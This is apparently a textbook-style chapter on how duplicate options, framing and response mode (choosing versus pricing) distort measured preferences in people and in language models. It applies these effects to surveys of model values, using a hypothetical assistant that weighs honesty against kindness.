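| With a copy, elimination by aspects | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Under Luce's rule, choices are made as if each draft's value had its own independent noise. Elimination by aspects is closer to correlated noise, because a copy has the same features as the original. An assistant that wavers between honesty and kindness would therefore tend to choose as elimination by aspects predicts. An assistant without that conflict would also tend to choose this way if it recognised the copy and treated the two gentle drafts as one option.

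A mixed population can also break independence even when every member is consistent. If half the commuters always drive and the other half don't care which bus they take, a new blue bus takes passengers only from the red one. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, asked people which foods on a menu were most like a given food. They checked whether their respondents were a mixture of different groups and found no sign of it, yet independence failed. It failed almost as badly on randomly assembled menus as on menus designed to make it fail, so a researcher cannot avoid the problem just by leaving out such menus.

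### The copy test on a decision model

In October 2026 Rajput and colleagues used a near-copy to test which of the two rules better describes Jev, the commercial decision model from the previous section. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis before measuring anything, then made 299,463 calls to the model. Jev labelled customers' messages and news stories, and the main analyses used only the messages and stories for which the right label and the most probable wrong label each had a probability of at least 5 per cent.

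The researchers measured the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's. A shift of 0.1 changes the odds by about 10 per cent, and a shift of 0.69 doubles or halves them. They started with these two labels and added a third of one of five kinds: a label from an unrelated subject, a random label from the same set, one similar to the right answer, one similar to the wrong answer, or a paraphrase of the wrong answer.

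Every kind of addition shifted the odds by more than they varied between repeated calls. In the two main sets of customer messages, even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 between repeated calls. The paraphrase had the largest effect, at 0.43 to 0.52.

The paraphrase also served as the copy test. These are the average probabilities before and after adding it to the list, along with each rule's predictions.

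| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's rule predicts | about 49% | about 25.5% | about 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The right label lost almost no probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, when an exact duplicate should have received half. Rajput and colleagues had set numerical criteria for both rules in advance, and Jev met neither. Jev seems to treat a paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original.

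The distortion also grew with the length of the list. When the researchers added unrelated labels, the typical shift in log-odds between the same two labels rose from 0.26 with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1.02 changes the odds by a factor of nearly three. Adding related labels caused a smaller shift, but it still reached 0.80. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) likewise finds that as lists get longer, language models choose less accurately and increasingly favour options near the start.

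Jev classified texts that each had a right answer, and the study tested only one version of it. The size of these shifts therefore can't be carried over to a survey of values, which might require a choice between honesty and kindness. The warning about listing options together still applies, because tests of language models' values usually put all the options in the prompt. A second model, which scored each label separately, kept the odds between the original two labels almost constant. A small general language model that read all the labels in its prompt was much less stable than Jev, and one added label typically shifted its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10.

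Paraphrases can have a very different effect in another model. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) gave a small decision model a customer's question about credit-card fees. The model gave the right label 91 per cent of the probability and a label about finding cash machines 3 per cent. When they added five paraphrases of the cash-machine label, the right label fell to 17 per cent. Luce's rule cannot explain a drop that large, because the right label would still have had about 79 per cent if each paraphrase had been as strong as the original. The original cash-machine label also rose from 3 to 58 per cent, which breaks regularity. Ahmmed and Tuhin attribute the problem to the model processing all the options together, which lets similar labels raise one another's scores.

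### What duplicates do to a count of honest choices

A common way to summarise a model's values is to count how often it chooses the option that represents each value. Duplicate options can change this count even if the model's values stay the same. Suppose the assistant follows Luce's rule and chooses the candid draft, which represents honesty, 40 per cent of the time from the original pair. Adding a copy of the candid draft raises honesty's share to 57 per cent, and adding a second copy raises it to 67 per cent. Adding a copy of the gentle draft to the original pair instead lowers it to 25 per cent.

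If the assistant eliminates by aspects, candid drafts get 40 per cent of the choices in total, whichever draft the researcher copies. But a researcher who copies the gentle draft and records only the most popular one will misjudge which value the assistant prefers. The candid draft then leads each gentle draft by 40 per cent to 30, although the assistant still prefers kindness 60 per cent of the time. Under Luce's rule, both gentle drafts would have stayed ahead. Adding up the choices for each value therefore works under elimination by aspects but fails under Luce's rule, while looking for the most popular draft works only under Luce's rule.

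Real choices rarely include exact copies, but they often include several ways of acting on the same value. A dilemma might offer "tell her everything", "tell her the main point" and "say nothing", and a researcher might count two of these as honest. If the researcher compares this dilemma with one that has one honest option and one kind option, the result depends partly on how many options the writer thought of.

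Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, measured how adding options changes such counts. They gave people and 15 language models 307 moral dilemmas, first with two options and then with two more. One new option was a compromise between the original two, and the other changed the terms of the problem. People and most models often preferred the compromise to either original option. Choi and colleagues then used another language model to label the values behind the chosen options. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, truthfulness fell by about 2 percentage points among people and by between 0.5 and 3.7 points in the seven models reported in detail, while wisdom rose in all seven.

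This differs from the compromise effect with the cameras because the added option itself gained the share. Choosing it isn't necessarily inconsistent, since an option that preserves most of what matters on both sides may be better. A model can choose it without giving less weight to truth, even though the number of truthful choices falls.

How the added options are written may also matter. The 15 models chose one of the additions 41 per cent of the time when people had written them and 82 per cent of the time when GPT-5 had. People chose them at almost the same rate in both cases, 60 and 62 per cent. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, which could explain some of the models' increase, but people's similar rates make it less likely that the dilemmas explain all of it. The models chose an original option 59 per cent of the time in the first set and 18 per cent in the second,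 so a value that only an original option represents could be chosen at most that often.

Rajput and colleagues advise users to compare probabilities only within one list of options and to remove near-duplicates. Using the same list for every model isn't enough if the list contains near-duplicates. Suppose two assistants both choose the candid draft over a gentle one 40 per cent of the time, but one follows Luce's rule and the other eliminates by aspects. If a second gentle draft is added, the first will choose the candid draft 25 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. A league table based on the longer list would show a large gap in honesty between them, even though they choose the candid draft equally often when there are no duplicates.

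## How wording changes a choice when the facts stay the same

A choice can also change when the options stay the same and only their description differs. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. The standard example is a problem about a disease, which Tversky and Kahneman gave to students in the United States and Canada and reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981).

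### The disease problem

In one experiment, students imagined that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and chose one of two programmes to fight it. One group read the programmes' results described as lives saved, and another read them described as lives lost.

| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% |
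| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% |

Both versions describe the same two programmes. If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 means that 400 die. In both versions, the risky programme offers a one-third chance that everyone lives, and each programme saves 200 people on average. Yet the share of students who picked the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower in the second version. Each student saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have picked the sure programme in the first version and the risky one in the second.

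Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for less as the total grows. Suppose saving n lives is worth √n and losing n lives is worth −√n.

| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 |
| Lives lost | −√400 = −20 | ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3 |

The chooser prefers the sure programme in the first version and the risky one in the second. If every life counted equally, the programmes would tie in both versions. (In the full account, *prospect theory*, people also weigh probabilities unevenly and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.) This chooser cares only about the number of lives, so the reversal doesn't require a second value.

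Another of their experiments makes competing values an even less likely explanation. People faced two decisions at once. In the first, 84 per cent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87 per cent took a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The 73 per cent who made both popular choices ended up with a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices together would have given them the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Only 3 per cent picked that combination. When a separate group of 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. No weighting of gains against losses could justify the worse combination, because its gain is smaller and its loss is larger.

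### The "at least 200" objection

The two versions of the disease problem are equivalent only if the numbers are exact. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Someone who reads the problem this way has a good reason to choose differently in the two versions, because more than 200 people might live under the sure programme in the first and more than 400 might die under it in the second.

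David Mandel tested this reading in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). The framing effect vanished when he stated that the numbers were exact, but appeared as usual when he wrote "at least" instead. In a third experiment, most people said they had understood the standard wording as "at least", and the effect depended strongly on their interpretation.

Chick, Reyna and Corbin reached the opposite conclusion in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016). They used instructions, worked examples and quizzes to make sure that participants filled in the missing half of each sentence correctly, so that saving 200 meant the other 400 would die. Participants still showed robust framing effects. The ambiguity probably explains some, perhaps much, of the effect in the standard problem, but it can't easily explain what remained after this training. It also doesn't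 explain the effect in the paired gambles, where both the amounts and the chances were explicit.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) also describes an experiment with a more realistic medical choice, between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some respondents read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and its aftermath, and that all 100 live through radiation. Others read that 10 of 100 die from surgery or in its aftermath, and that none die during radiation. Both groups also got figures for later years. After one year, 68 surgery patients and 77 radiation patients were still alive, but after five years the figures were 34 and 22. Of the respondents who saw survival figures, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who saw mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

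Tversky and Kahneman call the broken rule *invariance*. If the chooser would agree on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, both should lead to the same choice. Under this definition, the chooser decides which differences matter, which is important when a frame emphasises a value.

### Three kinds of framing

In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998), Levin, Schneider and Gaeth argue that researchers had been using one name for several different effects, and they distinguish three of them.

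| Kind | What the wording changes | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | Whether the outcomes of a sure and a risky option appear as gains or as losses | The disease problem | People take more risks to avoid losses |
| Attribute framing | Whether one feature of a thing has a positive or a negative label | Beef that is 75% lean or 25% fat | People rate the thing higher under the positive label |
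| Goal framing | Whether a message stresses the benefit of acting or the cost of not acting | A leaflet about checking for breast cancer | The cost is sometimes more persuasive |

These effects need different explanations. Attribute framing involves no gamble, so attitudes to risk can't explain it. It more likely works because "lean" brings good associations to mind and "fat" bad ones. Goal framing is the least dependable of the three. O'Keefe and Jensen (2009) pooled studies of messages that encouraged people to get checked for disease and found that stressing losses was only very slightly more persuasive than stressing gains.

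Attribute framing is the easiest kind of framing to apply to the assistant's drafts. A developer's instructions could describe the candid draft as covering nine of the story's ten problems or as missing one of them. If the assistant sent the candid draft only under the first description, that would be a framing effect, whatever the assistant thought about honesty and kindness.

Risky-choice framing replicates well in people, although the effect is usually smaller than in 1981. Anton Kühberger's meta-analysis, *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (1998), covered 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found a small to moderate average effect that varied a good deal with the design of the experiment. The Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly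 half the original 1.13. For two equally popular programmes, 0.6 would be a gap of 25 to 30 percentage points, which is still large for a change of wording.

### Framing and plain paraphrase in language models

Language models also change their answers when someone rewords a question, even if the new wording has no slant. A study of framing therefore has to find out how many of the changes would also have happened with neutral rewording.

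*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of wording with FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 two-option scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, Supreme Court cases and clashes between people's roles. It uses three kinds of frame, all meant to preserve the facts. *Value-tinted narration* retells the whole scenario to emphasize one value without naming it. A *temporal slice* describes an option's results as immediate or distant. *Narrative vividness* describes an option as a scene of action, so that "censor the post" becomes hitting a button and stopping the post from spreading.

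Hwang and colleagues asked each model every question ten times, took its most frequent answer, and counted how often a frame changed that answer. The paper's headline flip rate of 28.6 per cent is the overall figure for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in the detailed results. Mistral 7B flipped in 21.9 per cent of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 32.3 per cent. As a baseline, the researchers also paraphrased the scenarios without adding a frame. The flip rates after these paraphrases are in brackets.

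| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

On average across the six model families that Hwang and colleagues compared, value-tinted narration flipped decisions about 21 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, and temporal framing about 9 points more often. Vivid language had no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Without the paraphrase baseline, a researcher would have concluded that vividness flipped about one in six of Llama's decisions.

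Most of Llama's flips after a paraphrase came with only a small change in its answer probabilities, as one would expect if the model was close to indifferent, but more than half of its flips under value-tinted narration came with a large change.

Even so, these rates don't measure how often a frame would flip a model's decision in ordinary use, because Hwang and colleagues aimed every frame at the option the model had not chosen. After recording the model's answer to the plain scenario, they retold the scenario in terms of a value that favoured the other option, or described the other option's results as immediate and the chosen option's as distant, or described only the other option vividly. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but frames written without knowing the model's first answer would often support that answer, and so would flip fewer decisions. The paraphrases weren't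 aimed at the other option, so the gap in the table is between deliberate pushes and undirected rewording.

Some of the frames probably changed the facts as well. In the original version of one moral dilemma, sacrificing a child has "the potential to save countless lives". In the version tinted with the value of security, the sacrifice is a "guaranteed path" to their survival and the only action that will work. This example still received full marks for quality, including for keeping the facts. The value-tinted versions, which had the largest effect, averaged 4.4 out of 5 for keeping the facts, compared with about 4.9 for the other two kinds.

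A similar doubt applies to the temporal frames, which flipped between 55 and 79 per cent of the three models' medical triage decisions. Urgency ought to affect which patient is treated first, so if one patient's description contains "right now" and the other's contains "in the long run", the model may reasonably treat the wording as evidence of how urgent each case is.

### Shopping cues

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models on a benchmark of 140,000 shopping choices. In each, a shopper asks whether to buy a standard product or a better one that costs more. A sentence before the question presents the purchase as either indulgent or practical. For instance, the shopper may want a chef's knife as a treat after a demanding project, or as an ordinary purchase.

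On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often after a cue about pleasure as after a practical one. Every model shifted in this direction. Most of the difference came from the practical cues lowering premium choices, since the models already leaned towards premium products without a cue.

Some of these cues are not frames in the strict sense, because they contain information about what the shopper wants. A good assistant should take notice when a shopper asks for "a solid replacement without overpaying". The payment cue is closer to a pure frame, since the shopper keeps any leftover money whether they pay with a gift card or from a bank account. It had the smallest effect of the five cues that Sun and colleagues tried. The gift card raised premium choices by 36 per cent, compared with 248 per cent for the treat. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be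 inferring what the user prefers.

It would be natural to conclude that the cues made the models care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues could test this directly. They write the value of a product as

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

where α_Q and α_P are the weights that the chooser's attention gives to quality and price. If a cue about pleasure raises α_Q relative to α_P, the model should respond more strongly to a small improvement in quality and less strongly to a rise in price. They varied both in small steps, using the ten models whose answer probabilities they could see. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. In 12 per cent both went the wrong way, and in the remaining 62 per cent only one went the right way. An observer who saw only the choices would have inferred a shift in values that mostly did not show up when the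 researchers measured the weights.

The cues had less effect when the model was already sure of its answer. Some of this is arithmetic. A cue that adds 1 to the log-odds of an option raises its probability from 50 to 73 per cent, but from 95 per cent only to 98. Sun and colleagues found that the cue's effect on the log-odds also shrank as the model's uncued choice became more certain. The same cue can therefore look strong or weak depending on how many close calls the researcher includes, and the flip rate on one set of questions is a poor guide to the rate on another.

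Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. The two largest Qwen 3 models responded less than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B responded about three times as much as Gemma 3 4B. The commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than Qwen 3 32B. Letting the four Qwen models reason before answering did not reduce their sensitivity, and significantly increased it in two of them.

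*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in older models. One of its questions gives the chooser $1,000 and then offers either a sure $500 or an even chance of another $1,000. Another gives $2,000 and then offers either a sure loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. On six questions about preferences, including this one, the large model Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and the earlier Claude 2 to only one. More capable models answered more like people, including making the same mistakes.

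By contrast, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on a range of cognitive biases and found that greater size reduced biased answers by up to 39.5 per cent. Size may well help with some biases and not others, so a developer can't assume that the next model will be less sensitive to wording.

### Moral questions, pressure and criticism

Rewording a moral question can change the answer in a way that looks like a change of principle. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing over acting, more strongly than people did.

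A model that favours inaction may be applying a principle, since many moral philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Cheung and colleagues found a second bias that is easier to attribute to wording. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could change their decision even when the physical action was the same. The 490 people in the study showed no such tendency.

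Suppose someone asks the assistant, "Should you tell the user that the plot fails?" and it answers "no", which appears to put kindness first. Asked "Should you keep quiet about the plot?", it again answers "no", which now appears to put honesty first. A researcher who asked only one question would report a clear value, and one who asked both might report a conflict, but a habit of saying "no" is enough to explain the answers. Changing the format can have similar effects. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements.

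Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, looked for limits to such shifts. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dilemmas between pairs of values, such as personal freedom and security. Another model, GPT-4o, scored how strongly each answer expressed each value. In one condition, they added an urgent message to the prompt, telling the models that any delay would bring total failure and that they must choose immediately, without compromise. Security then gained priority and pleasure lost priority in all ten models.

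But the message changed the facts as well as the wording. Stable values may require giving more weight to security in an emergency. The ban on compromise also changed which answers were available. The result shows that the models' stated priorities depend on the situation, but it's weak evidence that pressure distorts them.

In another condition, Zhang and colleagues told the models that some critics see harm in prioritising a certain value, and asked them to assess the criticism and discuss the value's possible downsides. This "negative framing" differs from Tversky and Kahneman's because it requests a different piece of writing. Six of the ten values, among them tradition, achievement and pleasure, then received negative scores in all ten models, which mostly shows that the models followed the instructions. Self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) kept a neutral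 or positive score in every model despite the prompt, and security and benevolence did so in five of the ten. These scores are better evidence of a settled evaluation than negative scores would have been, though they may also reflect how rarely the models' training texts criticise those values.

### When a frame draws attention to one value

Suppose a user tells the assistant that they spent two years on the story and will submit it to a magazine on Friday. One version of the message opens with the deadline and dwells on it. The other opens with the two years of work and mentions the deadline at the end. The assistant sends the candid reply to the first and the gentle reply to the second. The facts are the same in both versions, so this fits the definition of a framing effect. But honesty and kindness also seem to be involved, because the deadline makes candour more important and the two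 years of work make kindness more important.

A small extension of the weighted scores from earlier makes the connection clear. Let each value have a standing weight w, and let the frame multiply it by an amount of attention a. The candid reply is 5 points more honest than the gentle one and 6 points less kind, so it wins when

5 × a(honesty) × w(honesty) > 6 × a(kindness) × w(kindness)

When honesty and kindness have equal weights, the candid reply is chosen if honesty gets more than 1.2 times as much attention as kindness. If honesty's weight is 0.1 and kindness's is 0.9, honesty must get more than 10.8 times as much. A frame that works by directing attention can therefore change the choice only if the neglected value already has some weight. If honesty has none, no amount of attention to it will lead to the candid reply.

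Framing and value conflict therefore interact, so they are not always competing explanations. In this model, an assistant that cared only about kindness would send the gentle reply to both messages. One that cared about both values could change its reply with the wording, but only if the totals were close. The FRAGILE results fit this account fairly well, since emphasising a value changed the models' decisions while vivid language did not.

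It is still unsafe to infer a value conflict from a flip. The assistant may take the emphasis on the deadline as a hint that the user wants criticism, which would change its estimate of the user's wishes without changing the weight it gives each value. An assistant that cared only about pleasing users could switch for that reason. The shopping experiments are another reason for caution, because most combinations of model and cue lacked the changes in sensitivity that a shift of attention should produce. The disease problem also shows that a frame can reverse a choice when only one value is at stake.

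On one view, such a flip is a fault. If the facts are the same, the reply shouldn't depend on which of them comes first. An assistant that responds to emphasis lets whoever words the request decide which of its values it acts on. An author who wanted praise could get it by writing at length about the two years.

The other view is that emphasis can correct an omission. When the deadline came at the end, the assistant may have overlooked it and sent a reply it would not otherwise have sent. In that case, the wording that stressed the deadline produced the choice that better reflects the assistant's values. The same could be true of the lung cancer patients' choice. Mortality figures may make people overrate the immediate danger of surgery, or survival figures may lead them to overlook it. The size of the framing effect doesn't show which is happening.

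Hwang and colleagues tried to remove framing effects with VALIGN, a method that combines an instruction to rely on core values with direct changes to the model's internal activity. It cut Llama's overall flip rate from 28.6 to 13.2 per cent. On the triage scenarios, it also made all three models' answers somewhat more accurate than they had been under the frames. On the role conflicts, however, accuracy fell for Llama under every frame, and for Mistral it fell by 18.8 points under value-tinted narration. VALIGN changed more than the response to framing, so these falls don't prove that the frames had been helping, but they do show that a steadier model can be less accurate. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that whether to keep a bias could depend on how well it works in practice.

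Tversky and Kahneman's appeal to reflection could in principle help decide between the two views. If the assistant would send the candid reply after considering both facts with equal care, the message that played down the deadline had misled it. If it would still hesitate, it values the two replies about equally, and neither message revealed a preference that the other had hidden.

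## How choosing, pricing and rating give different rankings

An agent's ranking can also depend on the kind of answer requested, which psychologists call the *response mode*. In the classic case, people choose the safer of two bets and then put a higher price on the riskier one, although the bets and their descriptions stay the same.

### The safer bet and the dearer bet

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) used pairs of bets like this one. A bet's expected value is its average result over many plays.

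| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they later put a higher price on the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one in only 6 per cent of cases. Among the students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

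Indifference between the bets is a poor explanation for the reversals. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later reversed their preference and 3.06 if they did not.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random error could be the cause. Suppose that a proportion p of people truly prefer the safer bet, and that everyone makes mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of answers that favour the safer bet both times and the riskier bet both times. Let b be the share that choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, and c the share that do the opposite. Then

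p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The observed shares were a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits.

Their explanation is that people set a price by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A $4 prize with a 99 per cent chance needs almost no adjustment, while a $16 prize with a 33 per cent chance needs a large one. Selling prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for the safer bets and $3.56 above it for the riskier ones. A second experiment, in which people gave buying prices for 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The more the riskier bet's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher, but the size of the prizes had almost no effect on which bet they chose. The possible losses affected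 choices but not prices.

In a third experiment, 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third round, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. The experimenters then tried to talk these 11 out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after hearing about a *money pump*, in which a trader sells someone the riskier bet at that person's own high price, swaps it for the safer bet the person prefers, buys the safer bet back at the person's low price and starts again. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

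The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe the result and tried to make it disappear. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including weak incentives, a habit of asking for more when selling, and the use of psychologists as experimenters, whom participants might suspect of playing tricks. They let participants say they were indifferent, and in one experiment they asked what sum of cash was worth as much as the bet, without mentioning a sale. The reversals still occurred. Among people who had chosen the safer bet, 56 per cent of answers reversed when the pay was a flat fee and 70 per cent when real winnings depended on the answers. Real winnings clearly did not remove the effect, though they may not have strengthened it either, since these figures leave out everyone who chose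 the riskier bet.

### How a fixed sum of cash finds the cause

By the late 1980s there were several rival explanations. People's choices might be *intransitive*, meaning that they prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to some sum of cash, and that cash to the safer bet. Or their choices might be consistent with one another while their prices didn't match those choices. A third possibility was that the usual method of encouraging honest prices, in which a random offer decides whether the person sells the bet, gave misleading prices when people did not follow expected utility theory.

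Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, designed an experiment that could distinguish these possibilities. They addressed the third by using prices only to rank the bets. At the end, a participant might play the bet they had chosen from a pair or the one they had priced higher, so the exact price did not matter.

To separate the other two explanations, they added a fixed sum of cash. The pair of bets above shows how this works, with invented answers:

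1. The participant chooses between the two bets and takes the safer one.
2. The participant prices each bet separately, at $3.88 for the safer one and $7.50 for the riskier one. This is a reversal.
3. The participant chooses between the safer bet and $5, and between the riskier bet and $5. The experimenters set the $5 beforehand.

The $5 in cash lies between the two prices, so someone whose choices matched their prices would take the $5 over the safer bet, and the riskier bet over the $5. Each of the four possible combinations of answers indicates a different fault.

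| Safer bet or $5? | Riskier bet or $5? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | Riskier bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| Safer bet | $5 | Riskier bet overpriced and safer bet underpriced | 18.4% |
| $5 | Riskier bet | Choices intransitive | 10.0% |
| Safer bet | Riskier bet | Safer bet underpriced | 6.1% |

In the first row, the participant's choices give a consistent ranking, with the cash first, the safer bet second and the riskier bet last. Only the $7.50 price for the riskier bet conflicts with it, since the participant would give up that bet for $5. In the third row, the prices agree with both cash choices, but the three choices form a cycle. Only a tenth of the reversals were of this kind, while about 84 per cent involved an overpriced riskier bet.

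Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by *scale compatibility*, which means that an attribute counts for more when the answer is in the same units. Prices are in dollars, so a bet's dollar prize counts for more in pricing than in choosing. If that is right, the effect should also occur without gambling, and they found a similar reversal with delayed payments. Most people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but most also put a higher price on the later payment. Eye-tracking evidence also fits, since people look more at probabilities when choosing between bets and more at amounts when bidding for them. In another experiment, people stated a bet's worth as a probability instead of a sum of money. This change, together with an allowance for random choice, was enough to account for the reversals.

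Calling the riskier bet "overpriced" assumes that the choices are the standard. The experiment shows that the price of the riskier bet disagrees with the choices, and someone who trusted prices more could say that people undervalue risky bets when they choose. Random error probably contributes to the reversals too. A reversal is more likely when a participant prices the riskier bet too high by chance, so a sample made up only of reversals will contain many such errors. But if the errors were symmetrical, they alone would produce reversals in both directions about equally often, and the observed reversals are not evenly split.

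In 90 per cent of the reversals, a single ranking fits all three choices, so there is no need to suppose that participants put safety first when choosing and money first when pricing, though they may well have cared about both. The study is still a good model for diagnosing inconsistency because its extra questions locate the step at which the answers stop agreeing, which can't be found by attributing the reversals to divided preferences.

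The same check would work on the assistant. Suppose it chooses the candid draft over the gentle one, but scores the gentle draft 8 out of 10 and the candid draft 6. A developer could add a reference draft that the assistant scores 7, and ask it to choose between that draft and each of the others. If it chooses the reference draft both times, its choices are consistent with each other, and only the gentle draft's high score conflicts with them.

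### Stable preferences with unequal noise

Lichtenstein and Slovic's test for random error assumed the same error rates for everyone. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In the loosest version of its model, someone who prefers the safer bet must choose it more than half the time and price it higher more than half the time, but the two rates can differ. A group who all prefer the safer bet could choose it 90 per cent of the time but price it higher only 55 per cent of the time. Their preferences would be stable, and the 35-point gap would come entirely from noisier pricing.

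Even the 1971 figures are possible under this rule, but only if nearly all the students preferred the riskier bet and priced it higher almost every time, yet chose between the two bets almost at random. That is hard to reconcile with the strong preferences they reported.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested whether the results of 323 earlier experiments were consistent with stable preferences. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 20 per cent differed significantly from what stable preferences allow, partly because overall percentages are weak evidence. When they used data that linked each person's choices to the same person's prices, and assumed that tastes and errors were normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. Surprisingly, people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when pricing in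 the other half. They tended to be more cautious when choosing if the options were a sure sum and a two-outcome bet, and when pricing if the bet had three outcomes.

Response mode seems to change people's answers, but a gap between two percentages is not enough to prove it. Researchers also cannot assume that asking people for prices always makes them look more willing to take risks.

### Judging options together or one at a time

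The students in 1971 saw two bets side by side when they chose, but only one at a time when they set a price. One student said that the value of the riskier bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". The lack of a comparison is a separate possible cause of the different rankings. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated it by asking for a price every time, whether people saw the options together or separately.

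He asked 116 students to imagine that they were buying a second-hand music dictionary.

| | Entries | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 10,000 | Like new |
| Dictionary B | 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for B. Among students who saw only one, those who saw A offered more than those who saw B. The evidence for this second difference was weak by itself (p = 0.1), but the shift between the two ways of asking was highly significant.

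Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. So when people see only one dictionary, the cover largely determines the price they put on it. When they see both, they can easily tell that B has twice as many entries.

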